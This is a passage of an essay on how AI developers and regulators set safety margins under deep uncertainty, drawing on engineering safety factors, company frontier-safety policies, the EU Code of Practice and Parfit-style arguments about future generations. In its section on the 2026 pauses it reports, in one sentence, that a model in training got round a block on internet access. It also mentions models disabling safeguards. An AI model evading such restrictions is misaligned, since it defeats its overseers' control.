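# Risks to future generations and the choice of AI safety margins under deep uncertainty

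## What a safety margin is and how one is set for AI

A safety margin is the gap between the estimated level of danger and the level judged unacceptable, kept because the estimate may be wrong. Engineers have long built such margins into walls, boilers and aircraft. The companies that build the most capable AI systems began writing down something similar in 2023, and the European Union followed in 2025. The companies estimate how much harm a new AI model could do, decide how much risk they will accept, and try to keep a margin between the two.

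When a company keeps a safety margin by holding back a model that could have helped find a treatment, patients go without that treatment, and a less careful rival may catch up. But too small a margin could lead to disaster. In the worst case, humanity would die out, and most of the loss would fall on future generations, who would never be born. Philosophers disagree about how much that loss should weigh against the interests of people alive now, and there is no agreed estimate of how likely it is.

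### Factors and margins in engineering

TU Delft's textbook *Probabilistic Design* uses S for the load on a structure and R for its resistance, the largest load it can bear. The safety factor is R/S and the safety margin is R − S. The structure stands as long as the factor exceeds 1 or, equivalently, the margin exceeds 0.

If a bridge can carry 800 tonnes and the heaviest traffic anyone expects weighs 400, its safety factor is 2 and its margin is 400 tonnes. If the steel turns out to be a quarter weaker than the supplier promised, the bridge can carry only 600 tonnes. If traffic also grows to 520 tonnes, the factor falls to about 1.15 and the margin to 80 tonnes, but the bridge still stands. A bridge with a factor of 1.2 would have been designed to carry 480 tonnes. The same weak steel would have reduced that to 360, and the bridge would have collapsed under the 400 tonnes its designers expected.

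Probabilistic risk assessment looks more exact than a safety factor. Engineers replace the single figures for load and strength with distributions, then compute the chance that the load exceeds the strength. A factor of 2 is generous for a load that hardly varies but leaves little margin for one that varies widely, and the computed probability reflects that difference.

Two probability curves can fit the same records about equally well and still give very different chances of an extreme event. Suppose a bridge can carry up to 800 tonnes, and records show that the heaviest load each year averages 400 tonnes, with a standard deviation of 80. A normal curve fitted to those figures gives a chance of overload of about 1 in 3.5 million a year. A lognormal curve with the same average and standard deviation has a longer upper tail and gives a chance of about 1 in 6,300, more than 500 times as high.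 Yet the two curves put the chance of a load above 480 tonnes at 15.9 and 15.4 percent, and an ordinary run of records would not show which curve is right. Hansson's *Safe Design* (2006) describes the same problem for the strength of materials, where the data often cannot decide between two distributions that differ greatly at the extremes.

The other reason is more fundamental. Hansson lists five things that safety factors protect against: higher loads than anyone foresaw, worse materials, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. An engineer could in principle put probabilities on the first two. The other three are mistakes in the theory or in its use, and it is hard to see how a calculation could accurately correct for the possibility that it is wrong.

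Hansson gives the example of a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The risk analysis gives a tiny probability of sinking, and lifeboats would cost more than 1,000 million dollars for each life they could be expected to save. He thinks a good engineer fits the lifeboats anyway. Some arithmetic shows how this can be reasonable. Suppose the calculated chance of sinking is one in a million, but there is one chance in a thousand that the analysis contains a serious mistake, in which case the chance of sinking is one in a hundred. The overall chance is then about eleven in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. Hansson's point is that nobody has measured the chance of such a mistake or the chance of sinking if there is one.

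In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) conclude that engineers need both probabilistic assessment and safety factors. Probabilistic assessment is good for setting priorities and comparing safety measures. But in most applications the uncertainties are too large for it to yield an objective probability of failure, and engineers still need safety factors to guard against dangers that can't be assigned a meaningful probability.

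A safety factor barely above 1 is enough when everything is known, and a large factor is for all other cases. This distinction resolves an apparent conflict with the Delft textbook, in which the simple factor approach suits cases where engineers know load and strength precisely, have a nearly perfect model, and face a negligible loss if they fail.

Engineers base the size of safety margins on experience with earlier designs, much of it with designs that failed. *Margins in design* (Brahma, Ferguson and colleagues, 2023) traces the practice back through French masonry of 1729, when Bernard Forest de Bélidor advised making walls a quarter thicker to allow for unknowns, and through the boiler explosions of the nineteenth century. In 1932 the American engineer F. R. Shanley worked on a factor of 1.5 for civil aircraft. He based it on the strength of earlier aeroplanes with good service records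 and did not regard it as fixed. Brahma and colleagues also warn that over-cautious or haphazard margins produce overdesigned products that cost more to make and use.

### Three ways of leaving room in AI

For an AI model, the estimated danger takes the place of the load, and the level of danger judged unacceptable takes the place of the resistance. The analogy is imperfect because an engineer can find the strength of a girder by loading girders until they break, whereas somebody has to decide what level of AI risk is unacceptable.

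Developers can create a safety margin by setting a threshold below the level of capability or risk they fear. They add safeguards or stop when a model reaches the threshold, or when they can no longer show that it has not. OpenAI acted on such doubt in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the highest danger level in its own policy. Within a month, it concluded that Astra did meet that level. The drawback of a low threshold is that it can cause false alarms, in which users get a harmless model late or in a restricted form.

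A safety margin can also be a delay before a model is released. The delay forgoes whatever good the model would have done in the meantime. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in September that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). If he is anywhere near right, a month's delay would mean many preventable deaths. A developer that delays also loses ground to its competitors. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

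The length of a waiting period can also differ from the delay it causes in AI progress. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to help build the next one, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested both waits in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These results come from one model of a process nobody has observed, but both delays are well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped pacing might provide.

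The third form is spending on staff, computing power and monitoring for safety work. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (The Next Web) reports that the monitoring OpenAI now requires on its most capable training runs adds roughly 20 percent to the computing they need. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment (making models reliably pursue what their developers intend) and other safety projects. This spending also slows a company down, though less visibly. A delay without it may achieve very little, since the estimate of danger may be no better at the end of the delay than at the start.

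### Existential catastrophe and deep uncertainty

Companies mostly test for harms on a scale that has occurred before, such as cyberattacks. The hardest questions about safety margins concern existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could contain. Such a loss could happen even if people survive, for example under a regime they can never overthrow.

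Nobody can base the safety margin for an existential catastrophe on a service record, because such a catastrophe can happen only once. The people setting the margin also face deep uncertainty, which means they do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the right model or the full list of outcomes. A roulette player knows the outcomes and their chances. On a wheel with 37 pockets, a bet on one number wins once in 37 spins on average. Hansson contrasts this with choosing between two dinner parties, where someone may clearly prefer one without having any probabilities to base that preference on. His use of "uncertainty" also covers cases in which even the possible outcomes are unknown.

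AI has all three problems. People don't agree on how likely an advanced system is to escape human control. They also don't agree on a model of how that would happen, so two careful people can draw opposite conclusions from the same test results. And there are presumably ways for things to go wrong that nobody has thought of.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI also differs from roulette because its chance of disaster isn't fixed but depends on what developers and governments do. That seems right, but it makes the risk harder to estimate, because anyone forecasting it must also forecast how the companies will behave, including how wide a safety margin they will keep.

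### Measure 4.1 of the European Code of Practice

The EU makes the clearest official demand for a safety margin in AI. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but gives little detail on how. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies that detail, and companies that sign and follow it are presumed to comply with the law. The part relevant to safety margins is Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

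Under that measure a company first divides each risk into tiers. It has to define the tiers by what models can do, make them measurable, and include at least one tier that its model has not yet reached. It then describes how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and justifies that method. Finally it applies the method to its model with a safety margin added. The margin must be appropriate for the risk, and it must allow for uncertainty of three kinds:

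- in the sources of risk, for instance because a model becomes more capable after the assessment;
- in the assessment itself, for instance because the testers failed to draw out everything the model could do, or because similar assessments have been wrong before;
- in the safeguards, which users or the model itself may get around or switch off.

Three of Hansson's five items from engineering have counterparts in Measure 4.1. A model that improves after testing is like a load higher than anyone foresaw, a safeguard that fails is like weak steel, and a test that misses an ability is like a faulty theory of failure. The other two items, unknown ways of failing and human error, have no separate entry there. The Code touches on unknown ways of failing elsewhere, in a requirement for open-ended testing that might reveal unexpected behaviour and in a recital on the precautionary principle.

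Other measures help enforce the margin. Under Measure 4.2, a company may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable, and it must act early if it can foresee that they will soon become unacceptable. Under Measure 7.2, it must give the EU's AI Office the details of the margin it used and the conditions under which its reasoning would fail.

Measure 4.1 contains no number, though, and adding one would be hard because the Code lets companies express their risk estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical", which can't be subtracted to give the width of a margin. The measure also doesn't mention future generations. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that each company decides for itself what level of risk is acceptable. The company has to decide in advance, which at least prevents it from changing that level just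 before a release. CSET also noted that acceptable levels were almost universally undefined in company practice at the time, and that the public would see only summaries of the company documents, and only in limited circumstances.

### What the companies have written down

The companies' own policies work in much the same way. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI will not release a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, the same requirement applies during development. OpenAI describes these levels by what a model can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a Critical model in cybersecurity as one that, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown security holes and work out how to use them to attack a wide range of well-defended systems, with no human directing it from step to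 step. But OpenAI's only guidance on how far below that level to stop is the word "sufficiently."

The 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* came closer to naming a margin. It allowed the company to release a model under its ordinary safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds that called for stricter ones, but it gave no unit for measuring that distance. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the policy also committed Anthropic to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026 and described it in the announcement as a voluntary framework (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026), in force since July, is organised around a safety roadmap and Risk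 Reports, and includes procedures for outside review of those reports.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, is likewise based on capability levels at which a model could do severe harm. The company leaves a safety margin by applying safety and security measures before a model reaches the critical level (Google DeepMind, 2025).

At all three companies, the judges are mainly insiders. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, also describes a role for a board committee. At Google DeepMind, an internal body must approve a safety case before a broad release, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in company terms. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. An outside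 review, Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the update but found the governance section thin and outside accountability limited. Anthropic goes somewhat further by providing for external reviewers, although examining a report is not the same as deciding what risk is acceptable.

The companies use broad language about whose losses count. Anthropic writes of catastrophic risks, OpenAI of severe harms, and Google DeepMind of severe risks. These phrases could cover the deaths of everyone's descendants as well as the deaths of people now living, but they don't specify how much weight to give either. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets European and Californian law, restates its mission to benefit "all of humanity" but doesn't specify whether that includes people who will be born in 2300.

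### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, practice changed before the documents did. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed on 18 August that the company had slowed the scaling of its models and paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks. OpenAI attributed this to a July incident involving its models and the AI company Hugging Face, and to early evidence about Astra. It kept its largest training run on hold for longer. The same day, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that had been mostly hypothetical in 2023, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. The second halt came in September, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a model in training had got round a block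 on internet access. That halt lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site ITHome.

Those halts followed trouble, but Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay he announced at Anthropic on 30 November. The company moved the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a model) for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It had decided that the next generation needed better alignment, and better protection against theft of the model, than the company had at the time. Of the pauses in 2026, this is the closest to a margin in the engineer's sense, which is room left before anything has failed.

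The delay is also hard to check. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone will decide when its security and alignment are good enough to start. It accepts that there was some delay, because the company had mentioned it in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The prospectus listed the delay among the risks to investors, because safety measures could slow the company relative to its competitors and cost it revenue.

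The numbers in 2026 practice are all lengths of delay: two weeks, 11 days and six weeks. No company has shown what level of danger would have called for a delay twice as long or half as long. Amodei wants a law that would let a regulator block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. As Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes, he proposes no values for the thresholds and leaves them to a qualified agency.

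Amodei does offer an aim. In a passage quoted by thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that risks can never be zero, but that the right choices can make them "very small". thezvi objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers the same phrase and concludes that many years of slowdown are needed, probably under an international agreement, because he does not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. Much of this dispute is about facts, such as how fast safety research moves and what China would do. But "very small" also has to be small relative to something, and facts alone can't settle what that should be.

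Suppose one more delay would lower the chance of human extinction by one in 100,000. For the eight billion people now alive, that is an expected saving of 80,000 lives, and the delay might well cause more deaths than that by holding back new medicines. If we also count a hundred future people for each person now alive, the expected saving exceeds eight million. The figure of one in 100,000 is invented, and under deep uncertainty nobody can supply the true one. Even a regulator who knew it would have to choose between the two totals by deciding whose losses should set the width of the margin, and neither engineering nor the company frameworks settle that question.

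## Counting harm to all people at all times equally

One view is that everybody's losses count the same, whoever they are and whenever they live, so a death in 2300 is as bad as a death this year. A regulator may give the later death less weight if it is less likely to happen, so that a harm with a 50 percent chance counts half as much as a certain one. But on this view she should not discount it merely because it comes later or because the victim is a stranger.

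This view combines two kinds of neutrality. An agent-neutral reason is the same for everyone, however they are related to the people affected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* uses the example of phoning a friend to make her happy. If the reason to call is that it would make someone happy, the reason is agent-neutral, and the caller has just as much reason to phone a stranger who would enjoy it equally. If the reason is that it would make the caller's own friend happy, it is agent-relative, and a passer-by doesn't share it. A time-neutral reason has the same strength whenever the benefit or harm occurs. Someone can accept one kind of neutrality and reject the other, as many people do when they think about their own lives.

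### Parfit's three theories

The philosopher Derek Parfit, who introduced the terms "agent-neutral" and "agent-relative", thought this mixture was a mistake. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared three theories of what a person has most reason to do.

According to the self-interest theory, each of us should do whatever would make our own life go best, counting every part of that life equally. The theory is therefore neutral about time but relative to the agent. It implies that a 20-year-old smoker should care about his lungs at 70 as much as about his lungs now, but need not care about anyone else's.

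The present-aim theory is relative to both the person and the time. It tells a person to do what would best achieve what he wants or values now. Parfit preferred a version that rules out irrational desires and supposes that the person knows the facts and is thinking clearly. Impartial morality is neutral about both person and time. In the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's version, each of us should aim for the greatest sum of happiness, no matter who enjoys it or when.

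Suppose an AI engineer with 40 years left to live has a vote on a delay that would lower the chance of human extinction by one in 100,000. The delay would add about three and a half hours to his own life expectancy. If it would also cost him a large bonus, he may well have reason to vote against it under the self-interest theory. Under the present-aim theory, his vote depends on what he most wants, which might be to see his model released or for humanity to survive. Under impartial morality, he should count the 80,000 expected deaths avoided among people now alive, and also everyone who might live after them.

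### Is the mixed position unstable?

Parfit objects that defenders of the self-interest theory must argue against both the moralist and the person who cares only about the present, and that their best argument against either one can be used against them by the other. He found the idea in Sidgwick. An egoist asks the moralist, "Why should I give up my own happiness for someone else's?" But someone who cares only about the present can ask the egoist, "Why should I give up a pleasure now for a greater one later?" The word "I" picks out one person among many, much as "now" picks out one time among many. If a reason can apply to me but not to you, Parfit sees no ground for denying that it can apply to me today but not tomorrow.

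In *Rationality and Time*, Parfit imagines a man called Proximus, who cares less about pain the further in the future it is. Proximus might choose ten hours of pain next year over one hour today. The best criticism of him is that pain hurts just as much when it comes later. Parfit accepts this criticism but points out that an egoist can't use it, because pain also hurts just as much when it is somebody else's.

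The egoist can reply that next year's pain will still be his, while another person's pain never will be. Parfit accepts this, but answers that it only proves that a difference in time is not a difference in person. The egoist still has to explain why a difference in person should matter so much and a difference in time not at all.

Parfit said that this argument shows only a structural flaw in the self-interest theory, and that the theory is not incoherent. Adams (1989), who also did not find the theory plausible, thought even this claimed too much. People who do find it plausible think it obvious that the difference between persons matters in a way that the difference between times does not, and Adams couldn't see why they owed Parfit a further argument. Everyone relies at some point on what seems obvious, and Parfit too gives rational importance to pain and none to the smell of eucalyptus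 without arguing for it.

Adams seems right that the analogy between "I" and "now" isn't enough to refute egoism by itself. Sidgwick thought the distinction between one individual and another was real and fundamental. If it is, it isn't odd for reasons to carry over from one day to the next but not from one person to the next. Parfit's answer depends on his theory of personal identity. He held that a person's survival over time consists largely in psychological connections, which can be stronger or weaker, so the unity of a life is less deep than most of us suppose. Someone who rejects that theory can remain an egoist without much difficulty.

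The second gap in using the argument on behalf of future generations is that someone who gives up the mixed position could adopt the present-aim theory instead of full neutrality. Parfit argued for a version of that theory, and a person whose strongest present aim is to ship a product has not contradicted himself. The argument also doesn't rule out every kind of partiality. Parfit noted that it is compatible with a parent's special duty to a child, because a child can't be yours at one time and not at another. The case for full neutrality therefore has to rest on the appeal of the idea itself, that suffering is no less bad for being distant in time or for happening to a stranger.

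Complete neutrality about time is also harder to accept than it sounds. In one of Parfit's cases, a patient wakes in hospital and can't remember whether he has had his operation. Either he suffered for ten hours yesterday, or he will suffer for one hour later today. Most of us would hope for the ten hours, since they would be over, but someone wholly neutral about time would hope for the single hour. Our inability to change the past doesn't seem to explain our preference. A prisoner who knows that he will be tortured this afternoon can't prevent it either, but he doesn't feel as if it had already happened.

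That case is less of a problem for the regulator than for the theory, because she never has to choose between a past disaster and a future one. She only needs to be neutral among future times, and preferring nearer future times to later ones looks much more like Proximus's mistake.

Parfit (2016) concluded in *Conflicting reasons* that impartial reasons decisively outweigh many self-interested ones, but that we often have sufficient self-interested reason to do what makes things go worse overall. This view gives the engineer with the bonus some latitude to act on self-interest. A government has much less, because its officials are not supposed to set safety margins to suit themselves.

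### From a billion years to a wide margin

At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit asks the reader to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the war that kills 99 percent. He thought the difference between that war and extinction was very much greater.

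Parfit was counting the people who would never live. His claim seems absurd if we count only the immediate deaths, since the smaller war would kill 99 percent of today's population, or 7.92 billion people, and the larger one would kill 80 million more. But the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If ten billion people lived in each century of that billion years, there would be 10<sup>17</sup> of them, more than ten million times the death toll of the smaller war. The comparison depends on the survivors rebuilding. If 80 million people could never recover a civilization worth having, the smaller war would itself be an existential catastrophe.

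People who aren't utilitarians can also agree with Parfit here. He expected support from those who put little value on a mere sum of happiness and care instead about science, the arts and progress towards a just world, because they too would think that the best achievements probably lie ahead.

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this line of thought to delay. Stars are burning now whose energy could support people, and he estimated that every second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies loses more than ten trillion possible human lives. At first this looks like an argument for haste, because faster technological progress would seem worth almost any sacrifice to someone who wants as many good lives as possible.

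Bostrom concluded instead that reducing existential risk matters more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas the delays people could realistically cause or prevent last years or decades, so such a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the future that an existential catastrophe would destroy. He claimed that, for a utilitarian who maximizes expected value, reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

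A number of that size follows if humanity's future would last a billion years and each year would be equally valuable. One more percentage point of probability that this future happens is then worth one percent of it, or 10 million years. The "over" is justified because humanity might not survive anyway. If its chance of survival is only even, a delay loses half as much value in expectation, so the same percentage point is worth 20 million years.

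On these assumptions, a developer's safety margin should be enormous. Anthropic's six-week delay in 2026 would have been worthwhile if it lowered the chance of existential catastrophe by about one in nine billion. No company could sensibly release a model while further waiting was still reducing the risk by more than that. But a permanent halt might forfeit most of what the future could contain, so the assumptions don't justify stopping forever. A six-week delay would also make things worse if it raised the risk by one in nine billion, perhaps by handing the lead to a careless rival.

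Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two philosophers then at Oxford, gave the best-known statement of the general position in 2021, calling it strong longtermism. *High risk, low reward*, a critical paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, sets out the version about value as two claims about the most important decisions we face today. The first is that any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future. The second is that any such option does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

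Greaves and MacAskill multiply a small change in the probability of humanity's survival by a very large number of future lives. One of their examples is the early search for dangerous asteroids in the 1980s and 1990s. An asteroid was very unlikely to wipe out humanity soon, so the search can have reduced the risk only slightly. Yet they estimate that it cost 14 cents for each life it could be expected to save. At that rate, a million dollars would be expected to save about seven million lives, nearly all of them in the future, which is far more than any ordinary charity could save with the same money.

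### Thorstad's objection

All these sums assume that we will probably get a long future if we avoid the present danger. Thorstad asks what happens if the danger continues. He accepts expected value and agrees that future people count equally, but he objects to the assumed length of the future.

Suppose each century of human existence is worth v, and each carries the same risk r of extinction. If r is 20 percent, the chance of surviving one century is 80 percent, two centuries 64 percent, and three about 51 percent. The expected value of the future is the sum of every century's value multiplied by the chance of surviving to its end, which equals v(1 − r)/r. The whole future is therefore worth as much as four centuries if the risk is 20 percent, and 999 centuries if it is 0.1 percent.

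If a safety measure cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged, it adds f times v, whatever the starting risk. For example, a 10 percent cut lowers a 20 percent risk to 18 percent. If humanity survives the century, it gets that century, worth v, and a future still worth 4v. Survival is therefore worth 5v, and raising its probability by two percentage points adds 0.1v. If the risk had started at 2 percent, the same proportional cut would have raised the probability of survival by only 0.2 percentage points, but survival would have been worth 50v, so the gain would again have been 0.1v.

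Even removing this century's risk entirely adds only v, the value of one extra century. That may be very good, but it is not astronomical. In this model, a higher level of risk doesn't change the value of a proportional cut, and it makes a cut of one percentage point less valuable, although people usually assume that greater danger makes prevention more important. With a constant risk of 20 percent, a cut of one percentage point is worth 0.05v, or about five years of human existence, compared with Bostrom's figure of over 10 million years.

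Thorstad considers several assumptions that could restore the larger figure. One is that later centuries might be better than this one, because more people will live in them or people will live better. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first, cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth is worth half a century at today's value. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries. Even with this faster growth, the gain is very large only when the risk is low. At 0.2 percent per century, it is nearly 50,000 centuries.

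Lowering the risk in every future century, as a good institution perhaps could, helps less than one might expect. Reducing a 20 percent risk by a tenth in every century is worth only five-ninths of a century. A 90 percent reduction would be worth 45 centuries, but it is hard to imagine an institution founded today that could deliver it.

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner (2025) found a related problem when they asked how the risk of extinction affects people's patience. Their model in *The Paradox of Doom* includes a yearly chance m that an individual dies and a yearly chance M that everyone does. A purely selfish person has no reason to distinguish between these risks, since he is dead either way, so he multiplies the value of next year's consumption by (1 − m)(1 − M).

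For someone who cares about his descendants as much as himself, individual mortality drops out of the multiplier if births replace deaths, because somebody in the family will be there to enjoy what he saved. The risk of extinction remains, since extinction would end his family too, so the multiplier is now 1 − M. Welfare 50 years from now keeps 95 percent of its weight if the extinction risk is 0.1 percent a year, but only 61 percent if the risk is 1 percent a year.

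Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to think extinction is more likely will become less patient, and so less willing to pay to prevent it. They argue for the lower willingness to pay in their discussion rather than deriving it from the model. They add, however, that if people think some measure, such as a pause in dangerous AI development, would actually lower the risk, their patience should recover as their prospects improve.

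This is a large exception, because safety margins are meant to lower the risk. In the formula for a constant population, if each year has the same value, the expected future lasts 1/M years. Halving a yearly risk of 1 percent extends it from 100 years to 200, and halving a risk of 0.1 percent extends it from 1,000 years to 2,000. The people in greater danger gain less, as Thorstad also found, but their expected future still doubles, so "paradox" is a rather strong word for the result.

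In these models, if the risk is a constant 20 percent per century, surviving this century is worth 500 years. A six-week delay would then be worthwhile if it cut the risk by about one in 4,300, even if the delay were as bad as losing six weeks of human existence. But a delay only postpones the improvements that AI would have made. If those would have made life a tenth better, a cut of about one in 43,000 would be enough. These thresholds are far less extreme than one in nine billion, but they still mean that a small cut in risk would justify a delay. Thorstad's argument therefore reduces the safety margin that a neutral regulator should keep, but there is still reason to keep one.

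### A short dangerous period

The most promising reply to Thorstad is that the risk won't stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that any technological civilization might pass through a "time of perils", when it has the power to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom to avoid doing so. If humanity gets through this period, the risk falls and we can expect to survive much longer. Preventing extinction now would then save all the safe centuries that follow, as well as the next one.

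Thorstad models this by supposing that the risk stays at 20 percent for some number of centuries and then drops permanently. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk from 20 percent to 18 percent, measured in centuries of human existence at today's value.

| Risk per century after the dangerous period | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
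| 0.1 percent | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 percent | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

So the reply works only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. *High risk, low reward* illustrates the first condition with a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend and a long life follows, she should spend heavily on staying alive. If it lasts a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, and she would be wiser to enjoy the time she has.

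The second condition is strict. For one percentage point to be worth 10 million years, with every century equally valuable, the later risk must fall to about one in ten million per century, even if the danger ends with this century. Toby Ord, a philosopher who thinks present risks are very high, puts the risk from natural causes alone, such as asteroids and volcanoes, at one in 10,000 over the next hundred years. For Bostrom's figure to hold, our descendants must therefore be about a thousand times safer from all risks combined than Ord thinks we are from natural ones.

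Ord hopes that such a fall will come as humanity grows more prudent, patient and united. Thorstad complains that this account lacks detail, and he tries to supply some. If a country with 5 percent of the world's people came to care about everyone, it would care about twenty times as many people, and he thinks it would give existential risk at most twenty times as much importance. He regards this as well short of what the reply needs.

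Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that as societies grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend a growing share of their resources on safety. In his model, this can eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for a short dangerous period, but he doubts two of its assumptions. The first is that consumption is the source of danger, whereas the people most worried about extinction mainly fear new technology. The second is that societies divide their resources well, although each country would prefer to let the others pay for safety.

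Settling other planets would protect humanity from an asteroid, but it would help much less against a superintelligent machine that had taken control of Earth. Thorstad finds it hard to imagine a few colonists on Mars holding off such a machine.

He leaves aside the most important argument for AI, which is that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period. A system that reliably did what its designers intended could detect engineered plagues, restrain reckless states and keep other dangerous systems from being built. The transition to such a system might take decades rather than centuries. If so, the dangerous period is short and this generation's safety margin matters a great deal.

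For that story to hold, however, the protection would have to work for millions of years without failing or being turned to another purpose. Bostrom's version places civilization under a single controlling power, and a regime that nobody could ever remove might itself be an existential catastrophe. A wide margin now would be valuable only if it led to control that people would still endorse later.

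A defender of the larger numbers only has to give this story some chance of being true. Suppose she thinks there is a 1 percent probability that the risk will fall to one in ten million per century after this one, and ignores every other possible future. Surviving this century is then worth 100,000 centuries in expectation, and raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 100,000 years. That value comes entirely from a possibility she considers very unlikely, and it is much less than Bostrom's figure but vastly more than five years.

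### When tiny probabilities take over

Bostrom used this reasoning in 2013 to calculate that, even on his most conservative assumptions, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be as valuable as saving a hundred million lives today. Suppose a health minister must choose between saving a million people for certain and funding a project with a one in ten billion chance of securing a future of 10<sup>17</sup> lives. The project saves ten million lives in expectation, so to maximize expected value, she would have to fund it and let the million die, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

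The problem would extend beyond large budgets, because almost any act has some tiny chance of affecting whether humanity survives. If the future is valuable enough, that chance outweighs everything else about the act, and ordinary considerations such as keeping a promise or treating a patient matter only insofar as they change it. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism.

Some people reply that extinction isn't a remote possibility. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19 percent for human extinction by the same date. These estimates are disputed, but a one-in-six danger isn't negligible. That is a fair reply, but a decision should depend on how much it changes the risk, and one company's extra week of testing may change a large risk very little. A law that binds every developer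 could change it much more, so the reply is more useful to a government than to an individual engineer.

Ignoring any probability below some threshold, say one in a million, could lead a regulator badly wrong if she takes her decisions one at a time, though it would be simpler. Suppose a thousand separate precautions would each lower the risk of extinction by one in two million. She would reject every one as too small to consider, even though together they would lower the risk by one in 2,000, an expected saving of four million lives among people now alive. She could avoid this by judging the precautions as a package, but then her decision would depend on which precautions she grouped together.

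Others put a ceiling on value, so that after some number of good lives, further ones add almost nothing. A tiny chance of a vast future then can't outweigh a guaranteed moderate benefit. Parfit objected to a related view, which limits how much value the number of happy people can add in any one period. Its supporters don't want to limit how bad suffering can get as more people suffer, and he argued that combining a limit on one with no limit on the other leads to absurd conclusions. A ceiling also means that extinction would hardly matter once enough good lives had been lived.

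The most uncomfortable argument for critics of expected value proceeds in small steps. Most of us would exchange the certain rescue of a million people for a 99.9 percent chance of rescuing ten million. We would probably then accept a slightly lower chance of rescuing ten times as many again. After 20,000 such exchanges, the probability has fallen to about one in 500 million, and the number of people at stake is unimaginably large. Anyone who rejects the final gamble must refuse one of the exchanges, but no particular exchange looks like the place to stop.

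Nobody has a fully satisfying answer to this problem, but it is much worse for some safety margins than for others. If a delay would lower the chance of catastrophe by one in a thousand, a regulator can support it without unusual reasoning, as she would a similar improvement in the safety of a dam. If the delay would lower the chance by only one in nine billion, no test of an AI system could detect the change or establish that the delay had not raised the risk by the same amount.

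## Special duties, discounting and the claims of individual future people

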